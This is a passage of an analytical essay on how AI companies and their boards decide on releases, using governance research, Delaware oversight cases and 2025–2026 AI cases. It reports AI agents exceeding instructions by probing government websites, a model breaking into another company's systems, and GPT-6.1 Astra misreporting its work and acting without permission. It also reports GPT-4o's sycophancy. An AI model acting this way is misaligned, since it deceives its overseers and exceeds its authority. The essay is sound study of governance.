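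Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Meta accounted for rivals in the danger threshold itself. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so its model doesn't reach the threshold if a rival's model already offers the same help.

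### Pausing alone and asking others to join

OpenAI has paused alone despite its clause. On 7 August 2026, the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It also held back training runs that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research tasks involving Astra were still on hold eleven days after the announcement.

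In September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

These pauses show that companies can hold back despite competition. But they came after OpenAI's unreleased model had broken into another company's systems, when lawmakers and technical experts were already demanding that the labs slow down. Pausing training also costs less than withdrawing a model that customers pay for. The August decision is better evidence of self-restraint because it followed from OpenAI's own tests of a model that had not been involved in the break-in.

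By the autumn, the companies were asking for limits that would bind everyone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, Condon reported, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 23 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked the labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

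The company's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also describes competition as a source of progress and choice. A summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI described its own pause as having a competitive cost and left the exact threshold open. A shared measure would help companies that are willing to hold back if the others do. It would do much less to restrain a company that wants to get ahead while the others wait, and without a threshold, companies don't yet know when the proposal would require them to stop.

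### Games in which players run AI companies

Role-play forecasts best when several sides react to one another, as AI companies do in a race. The largest set of games about such a race is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play AI companies and governments and decide over several turns what to develop and how to deal with the others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors, draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

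The game's organisers reported that races between the teams tended to destabilise it. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Corporate and national interests diverged, and a team could lose its lead through poor cybersecurity. The organisers concluded that good outcomes nearly always need cooperation between players who start with strong reasons to compete.

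The organisers' account of the game is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. The organisers described patterns they remembered and found important, and did not run matched versions of the game with and without race pressure. They also wrote the rules that determine how much a team gains by being first and how much danger it runs by neglecting safety. If those rules reward speed, players who hurry do so partly because it is a good strategy in the game.

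The organisers also use the game to teach people about the risks of AI, which may attract players who already worry about those risks and influence what all the players expect to happen. The scenario *AI 2027* has a similar limitation. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but only to help write a plausible story, which has no known error rate as a forecast.

A stricter version would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give each team the same model, test results and rival, then tell half that the rival had promised to hold back and half that it was about to release. The difference in releases between the two halves would directly measure the effect of the excuse that someone else will do it. Repeating the game with a public reaction to each release would show how far condemnation offsets that effect.

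Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence from markets is the better guide. Replaceable people gave up nearly all restraint when their choices were anonymous, even though they knew that others disapproved, while a clear norm may have preserved restraint in simpler settings. AI companies act in public, so they can lose staff, customers and the goodwill of regulators, but only if people outside agree that a release was wrong. Outsiders would probably condemn the release of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, but are less likely to condemn a slightly riskier version of something that three rivals already sell. The prediction is that a frontier AI company will hold back alone only where its peers and customers would condemn the release.

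## Boards: who sits on them, how they decide and what they must watch

A group usually decides whether a company releases a product, and groups often decide differently than their members would alone, as Brief's rerun of the Panalba case suggested. Economists have since examined which ways of deciding make a group treat outsiders worse.

### Consensus, averages and a boss who listens

Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010), in *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics*, set up small laboratory firms that could earn more by harming someone who had no say. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics* (2007), 192 students in Strasbourg played in groups of three, with two insiders running the firm and one outsider. The insiders chose how much the firm spent on reducing harm, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, each insider earned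 €5 and the outsider lost €6. At 5, the harm disappeared and each insider earned €2.50. If either insider quit, nobody gained or lost anything.

In some firms, the insiders had to agree, so they kept making proposals until the proposals matched. In others, a boss picked the number and the subordinate could only accept it or quit. Half the firms of each kind let the insiders send each other messages.

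| How the firm decided | Messages | Outsider's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No | €4.28 |
| Boss | No | €3.90 |
| Consensus | Yes | €4.80 |
| Boss | Yes | €2.33 |

When members could send messages, 15 of the 16 firms that decided by consensus harmed the outsider, compared with 8 of the 16 firms that had a boss. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without messages, 13 of 16 firms with a boss harmed the outsider, but the samples are small, so the evidence that messages made these firms less likely to do harm is weaker. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou think subordinates who could argue with the boss felt partly responsible for what the firm did. Two of those subordinates quit, while none did when messages were impossible.

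Consensus went wrong in two ways. When the insiders couldn't write to each other, the one with the kinder opening proposal conceded more, and the firm ended up on average about 70% of the way towards the harsher proposal. The kinder insider could tell himself that the other one had insisted. Messages weakened this pattern, but they also let the insiders make friends. In six of the consensus firms, the two insiders wrote about "we", meaning only themselves, and all six firms chose 0. Insiders wrote this way in only one firm with a boss.

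The 2010 paper added firms that averaged the two proposals. These firms treated the outsider better than consensus firms and firms where a subordinate had no voice. Averaging probably helps because neither insider can blame the other. Each proposal counts for half the result whatever the other insider does, whereas in a consensus firm, an insider who holds out for kinder treatment of the outsider may end up with no agreement.

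Boards mostly work by consensus. Directors deciding whether to recall a product can't average their votes, but they can write them down before anyone speaks. At an AI company, committee members could separately propose what share of users should get a new model in its first month, then average their numbers. Nobody has tested this on a real board, and two students splitting a few euros once are in a very different situation from directors who have worked together for years.

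### One director or seven

Sometimes a single objection is enough to stop a harm, for example when one director insists on an outside review or one engineer calls the regulator. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2022) worked out when a group is more likely than one person to produce such an objection.

His model assumes that some people care enough to act. Stopping the harm is worth *b* to them and acting costs them *c*, which is less than *b*. The rest never act. A lone person drawn from this population acts with a probability equal to the share who care. In a group of *n*, those who care are tempted to leave the job to somebody else. They settle on acting just often enough that the chance of nobody else acting equals *c/b*. The chance that at least one person acts is then

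*1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1))*

This formula doesn't include the share of people who care, and it holds unless that share is very low. Suppose a director thinks the downside of objecting is half as large as the benefit of stopping the harm. At least one of seven directors will then object 55% of the time. If only 30% of directors would object when alone, a board of seven is more likely to object than a single director. If all of them would object when alone, the board still stays silent 45% of the time, because each director assumes that someone else will speak.

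Campos-Mercade ran an experiment with 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three participants had €10 each, and a recipient with nothing got €5 if at least one of them paid €3. He identified the people who paid when they were alone, then told participants how many such people were in their pool of six. In games with two potential payers, these people relied on others' generosity, paying 69% of the time in pools where few others had paid when alone and 52% in pools where most had.

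When only one of the six people in the pool had paid when deciding alone, a group of three was 29 percentage points more likely than one person to help the recipient. When all six had paid, one person was 18 points more likely to help than a group of two. The advantage shifted from groups to individuals when about five of the six had paid. Campos-Mercade also found a turning point near 80% in 80 older studies of whether bystanders help a stranger, although he warns that his method would produce some such pattern even from random data.

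Only 39% of the people who voted alone in Brief's rerun wanted to withdraw Panalba, well below five in six, so with people like them, several who can each stop a sale are better than one. If seven such people could each halt sales alone, and none held back in the hope that another would do it, about 97% of boards would stop selling the drug. Under majority voting, the figure was about a quarter. Such holding back would lower the 97%, but letting any one member force a delay could still matter more than who the members are.

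### Worker directors

Researchers have studied who sits on boards more than how boards vote, partly because European law has changed the membership of thousands of boards. On Armstrong's board with stakeholder representatives, those representatives held a majority of the seats, which hardly ever happens in real companies.

The best evidence on worker directors comes from Germany. Until 1994, every German stock corporation had to let its workers elect at least a third of its supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. A reform then exempted corporations founded after 10 August 1994, as long as they had fewer than 500 employees, but kept the rule for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded just before and just after that date. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out a rise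 of more than about 4%.

Worker directors did not deter investment either. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors used more capital and outsourced less, with no clear change in profits. A 1991 reform in Finland had similarly mild effects, including a slight rise in wages. One explanation, which Jäger and Schoefer give in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), is that worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them.

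If worker directors can't noticeably raise the pay of the people who elected them, a single consumer representative probably couldn't force a recall. The comparison is imperfect because supervisory boards don't set wages directly, and none of these studies measured harm to customers.

Pollution is the closest thing to such a measure. Scholz and Vitols (2019) found that German companies where workers had more power on the board were more likely to adopt targets for cutting pollution, but no more likely to join symbolic schemes such as the UN Global Compact. That is encouraging, but setting a target doesn't guarantee a reduction, and companies with strong worker directors may differ in other ways that explain the result.

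The legal scholar Martin Gelter is more sceptical. In *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), he argues that workers often share shareholders' interest in harming outsiders, since both do well when the company does. His example is Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Labour representatives held ten seats on its supervisory board, and the state government, then left-wing, held two more. The board apparently didn't know about the cheating, but a fairly large number of employees must have. Gelter concludes that a company's conduct towards outsiders depends less on who elects the directors than on whether its compliance system works.

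The employee representative in Armstrong's role-play had the same problem, with 200 jobs at stake. Staff at AI companies have an extra reason to side with shareholders, because many of them own stock that can be worth far more than their salaries.

### Women directors and the speed of recalls

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) measures recall delays directly, using figures from senior FDA officials on how many days passed between each company first becoming aware of a defect and starting the recall. Kaitlin Wowak, who led the study, also worked on the finding about chief executives' stock options. The sample covers 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 listed companies from 2002 to 2013. Women held 14% of the board seats on average.

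A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of women on a board was associated with recalling products with the most dangerous defects 16 days sooner, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. It was also associated with 30% more recalls for minor defects, about three extra per company. Roddel's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women recalled the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction, which implies about 52 days instead of 80. Boards with women also announced 120% more minor recalls, which companies can often hide from regulators.

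One woman on a board was enough to increase the number of minor recalls, but serious recalls came faster only with at least two women, and faster still with three. A serious recall is expensive and embarrassing, so a director who is alone in pushing for one may have to give way. Rose's social responsibility officer and the consumer representative on Armstrong's board were also each alone.

Companies don't add women to their boards at random, so the researchers mostly compared each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between careful and careless companies, and several further checks gave similar results. But a company that appoints women after a scandal may be fixing its recall process at the same time. The effect may also come less from the directors being women than from their being new to the existing circle. Either way, a month's difference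 in recall timing matters when a device is killing people.

### The duty of oversight

Directors can't speed up a recall if they never hear about the defect. In Delaware, the duty of oversight requires a board to set up a system for reporting serious risks to it and to pay attention to the reports.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Its shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that paid the shareholders nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the principle in 2006 and gave shareholders two ways to prove a breach. They can show that the directors completely failed to set up a reporting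 system, or that the directors had one and consciously ignored it.

Either is hard to prove. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They are also suing on the company's behalf, which is normally the board's decision. So before they can question anyone or get a trial, they must set out specific facts suggesting that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability and can't judge the matter fairly. Hardly any plaintiffs won for more than twenty years, and judges still repeat Allen's description of the claim, quoted by Mondaq (2021), as "possibly the most difficult theory" on which a plaintiff might hope to win.

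In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, recalled all its products after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had killed three people. Tests had found listeria in its plants over several years. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* notes that managers received the results, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it, and no schedule for discussing it.

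In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors of an ice cream company argued that federal and state inspectors visited its plants regularly. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defence because following the regulator's rules doesn't show that the board was watching. Leo Strine, then chief justice, wrote that a board must make a good faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up a system for monitoring the company. Food safety mattered more than anything else at a company that made only ice cream, so the lack of any board-level system for monitoring it suggested that the directors hadn't tried. The law firm Jones Day told its clients in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) that the ruling was not a major change in the law.

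Two years later a court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, a much larger company. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. According to LexPlug's case summary, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Boeing's board had no committee for airplane safety and no regular process for hearing about it from 2011 until April 2019. Directors relied on whatever managers chose to tell them. Employees had complained that pressure to build the planes quickly was endangering safety, but the complaints never reached the board.

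In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the claims against the directors go ahead on two grounds. According to the D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, these were a lack of safety oversight before the first crash and a failure to heed the warning from that crash. Zurn also wrote that the board had "publicly lied" about how it monitored the plane. Potter Anderson, a Delaware law firm, reported that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

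Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and no trial tested them. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead got none of it, because directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders.

### Whether the rulings change boards

Evidence that such rulings change what directors do is hard to find. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the decision in a series of cases in which judges found that directors might be personally liable after a product disaster. Lawyers now advise boards to put their most dangerous risk on the agenda and record the discussion. At GM, by contrast, some staff took no notes at safety meetings. When shareholders inspect a board's minutes before suing, the lack of a record can count against the directors.

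But a board can fill its minutes without changing anything on the factory floor. Boeing, for example, agreed in the settlement to keep directors with expertise in safety or engineering and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do inspection work for the regulator. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Shareholders sued again, but this time the Delaware Court of Chancery found that they hadn't shown any failure of oversight, since by their own account the board had been attentive to safety.

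A better test would compare American companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated in states such as Nevada, whose courts don't automatically follow Delaware's rulings. The FDA has dates for when each company learned of a defect, so researchers could check whether, after 2019, Delaware companies started recalls sooner after learning of a defect than the others did. There may be too few medical companies outside Delaware for a clear answer.

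Even if the duty of oversight worked perfectly, it would leave a large gap, because it deals with boards that don't know about a risk. If directors hear about a risk, discuss it and lawfully decide to carry on, the business judgment rule protects them. Upjohn's managers knew about the deaths Panalba caused, so the board would have learned nothing new from a reporting system. The boards in Armstrong's experiments all knew about the deaths too.

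Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, gives directors no right to let a company knowingly break the law, even for profit. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which are promises that used to be voluntary. A board that knowingly allowed such a breach could therefore face a claim, although no court has considered the question. Anthropic will have many more shareholders who could sue once its shares are listed.

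### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The company belonged to a nonprofit whose directors answered to no shareholders, so nobody could legally overrule them. Four of the six directors supported the dismissal, and the other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

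Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many staff may have acted out of loyalty or because they believed the board had blundered, and the directors had explained themselves badly. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

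Lawyers whom OpenAI hired to review Sam Altman's dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. No release was at issue. The common description of the affair as a safety board losing to commercial interests therefore goes beyond the evidence. But the affair does show that formal independence gives a board little power when staff and investors can leave and take the business elsewhere.

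It also showed how little the directors had known. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Blue Bell's managers also knew things that its directors did not, though a product launch is much easier to notice than a laboratory result.

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but doesn't sit on that board.

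The committee's power is strong on paper, and its right to go beyond the company's own thresholds is unusual. But it learns about models mostly from managers. It reviews major releases, so it might never have reviewed an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o. The foundation's directors choose the committee's members, and when the new structure began, nearly all of those directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality protects frank discussion, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the committee has quietly delayed several models or approved them all.

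### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gave the outside check to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees choose their own successors. According to a *Fortune* article on the company's filing to go public (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026), they may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, and they elect a majority of its directors. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no general power over releases, only a say over risk reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing.

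The seven founders control the vote on nearly everything except the trust's directors, through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes and is held by their joint company. They keep this share even if they give away the 80% of their equity that each has pledged to donate, and lose it only once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days. Outside shareholders will therefore have almost no power to push for faster or slower releases. This removes the pressure that made the Bonn managers stingy, but it leaves users dependent on the judgement of the founders, who also run the company.

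The trust's power over the board has no end date, but it can be amended. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. If something similar applies after the listing, and the founders' share counts towards the majority, the founders could block any such change but would need other shareholders' support to make one. That would be a reasonable safeguard against an investor revolt, but a weaker one if the founders themselves fell out with the trustees. The trustees have never publicly opposed the company over a model, but from that alone outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with every release or lacked the power to stop one.

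### Assessors with a desk inside

Since the autumn of 2026, outsiders have also worked inside both companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, now had access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

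OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The assessors could fix part of what went wrong at Boeing and GM, because they can hear from an engineer before a manager softens the wording. But they have less power than bank examiners, who report alarming findings to a regulator that can restrict the bank. METR's staff can only tell the company and the public. Even narrow redactions can make an assessment less informative, since Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from one assessment. The companies also decide whether to invite the assessors back.

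| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Known instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Its own members | What managers told it | Yes, and it could dismiss the chief executive | No release; dismissal reversed in five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's directors | Mostly managers' reports on major releases | Yes | Chair declined to say |
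| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Risk reports that need its approval, and notice of some major decisions | Only in one special case | None public |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Much of what employees see | No | Not applicable |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Four organisations, by agreement with OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | No | Not applicable |

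No body in the table has both good information and the power to stop a release. The people who see the most can't block anything, and the committee that can block a release relies on managers for its information. Connecting them would take little effort. OpenAI could let its assessors take a warning straight to Kolter's committee. Anthropic could let METR's staff take one straight to the trustees, and let any single trustee delay a release for a few weeks.

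A safety body arguably doesn't need the power to block a release. Publicity influenced the carmakers more than lawsuits did, so an assessor who can publish a damning report may stop a launch without any formal authority. This works only if the report appears before the launch and people outside the company understand it. The prediction here is that a safety body will change release decisions only if it receives warnings directly, can block a release and cannot be dismissed by the people it checks. If a company withdraws or postpones a model mainly because of an assessor's report, that would count against this prediction.

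## What AI companies have done about known harms

To avoid picking only cases that fit the five predictions, this section considers only decisions where the company had evidence of harm before or while it sold the product, and where documents show roughly when it had that evidence. Documents include court filings, the company's own posts and press reports on internal papers. Ten decisions from 2025 and 2026 meet this rule in enough detail to compare, including several in which a company held something back. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, don't build frontier models, but they faced the same kind of choice.

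The ten cases can't show how often companies keep selling a product after an internal warning or how often they hold a model back, because companies can keep these decisions secret. A company that keeps selling has no reason to announce the warning, so outsiders hear about it only after a leak, a lawsuit or a death. A company that holds a model back may publicise its caution or keep quiet about it, and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has declined to say whether his committee ever stopped a release. The cases are therefore mostly scandals and publicised restraint. Claims about when a company learned of a harm also often come from the people suing it.

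### GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT after the April 2025 rollback, although its March study had linked the heaviest use with the worst outcomes. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In September it added parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer. In court it denied responsibility and said Raine had misused the product.

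OpenAI had tried to drop GPT-4o earlier in August for a different reason, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from the menu. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers who wanted it. Doctors had defended Panalba in much the same way.

In October 2025 OpenAI published something close to social accounting, estimating that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Clinicians also compared models' answers in difficult test conversations and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about psychosis and similar conditions.

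OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for another three and a half months, even though its own measurements showed that it had a safer substitute. These figures don't show how many people GPT-4o hurt, since distressed people would have used any chatbot. Of the ten cases, this one is the most like Panalba, but tetracycline did everything Panalba did, while GPT-4o's remaining users insisted that GPT-5 was no replacement.

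In November the Associated Press reported seven more lawsuits, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

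The litigation continued after OpenAI retired the model. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits and suits by Florida and British Columbia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Then eight more states sued on one day. They accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks and want courts to order penalties and changes to ChatGPT, Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Two days later Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In reply to the states, OpenAI said that it has age-specific protections that many rivals lack, including a version for teenagers introduced in August, and that it wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

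### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI knew of the harm to minors on its platform by October 2024 at the latest, when the mother in the *Garcia* case sued over her son's death. The company gave teenagers a separate, more restricted model that December. It stopped open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025, 13 months after the lawsuit, and said news reports and questions from regulators had led it to do so.

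The ban affected a small part of the business. Minors held 2.1 million of Character.AI's roughly 21 million American accounts, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The true share was presumably higher, since some teenagers would have lied about their age.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later a coalition of states told the court that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The states also worried that a buyer could undo the ban. The company had adopted it voluntarily, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), so nothing compels a new owner to keep it.

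By the end of November, Character.AI had disclosed only one bidder, a firm founded the day before Character.AI chose it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer secret. The firm offered $10 million in cash for the platform and its users' private chats, or about 48 cents per American account. The proposed terms don't restrict what the firm does with the chats, some of which are children's conversations about self-harm. Oregon had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*), and 42 attorneys general opposed the sale before the auction scheduled for 1 December.

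In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages that allowed this erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

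According to New Mexico court filings that Reuters reported in January 2026, Meta's child safety staff objected to romantic AI characters in early 2024. Meta said the state had picked its quotations selectively. If the filings are fair, the objections came about a year and a half before Meta deleted the passages. Two weeks after an earlier Reuters story, Meta began training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Meta has since agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety, mainly on its social networks, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

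### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on his social network X. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photographs if users asked. In August *The Verge* found that its video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. So xAI had public evidence of these problems months before late December, when X added a button that let users edit other people's photos with Grok.

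Within days, users were making sexualised images of women and children with Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that X users made and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's output over 11 days, so "about" would be safer than "at least". The group estimated that there were three million sexualised images in all.

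X first put the responsibility on its users. The Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's safety account as saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. On 9 January X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British regulator, then opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok.

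Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the platform in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The European Commission was still investigating X at the start of December, when an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or only had to enforce its existing rules.

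### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and could now "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026 and then postponed it again. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's advisers on well-being had objected to the plan, and that the company's system for guessing users' ages had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time.

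In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment first. OpenAI still had no launch date in September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Some minors would certainly have got through, and nobody knew how badly it would affect them. Kappes and his colleagues found that this kind of doubt, called impact uncertainty, makes people more careful, and OpenAI's stated reason fits that finding.

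### Models that companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and decided not to sell it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

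Anthropic was still making that distinction in September. It sold Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Restricting Mythos 5.1 was also good advertising and saved computing capacity when Anthropic was short of it. But the company did turn away paying customers for its strongest product.

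Four weeks after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released the model to the public without the most dangerous of those abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

The clearest case of restraint came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better than its predecessor at long tasks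 and at writing, so OpenAI gave up something customers would have wanted. OpenAI told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, which gave few customers a reason to leave. Gangwar (2026) noted at the time, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, that a later launch remained possible. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published tests of it.

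### Waymo on the freeways

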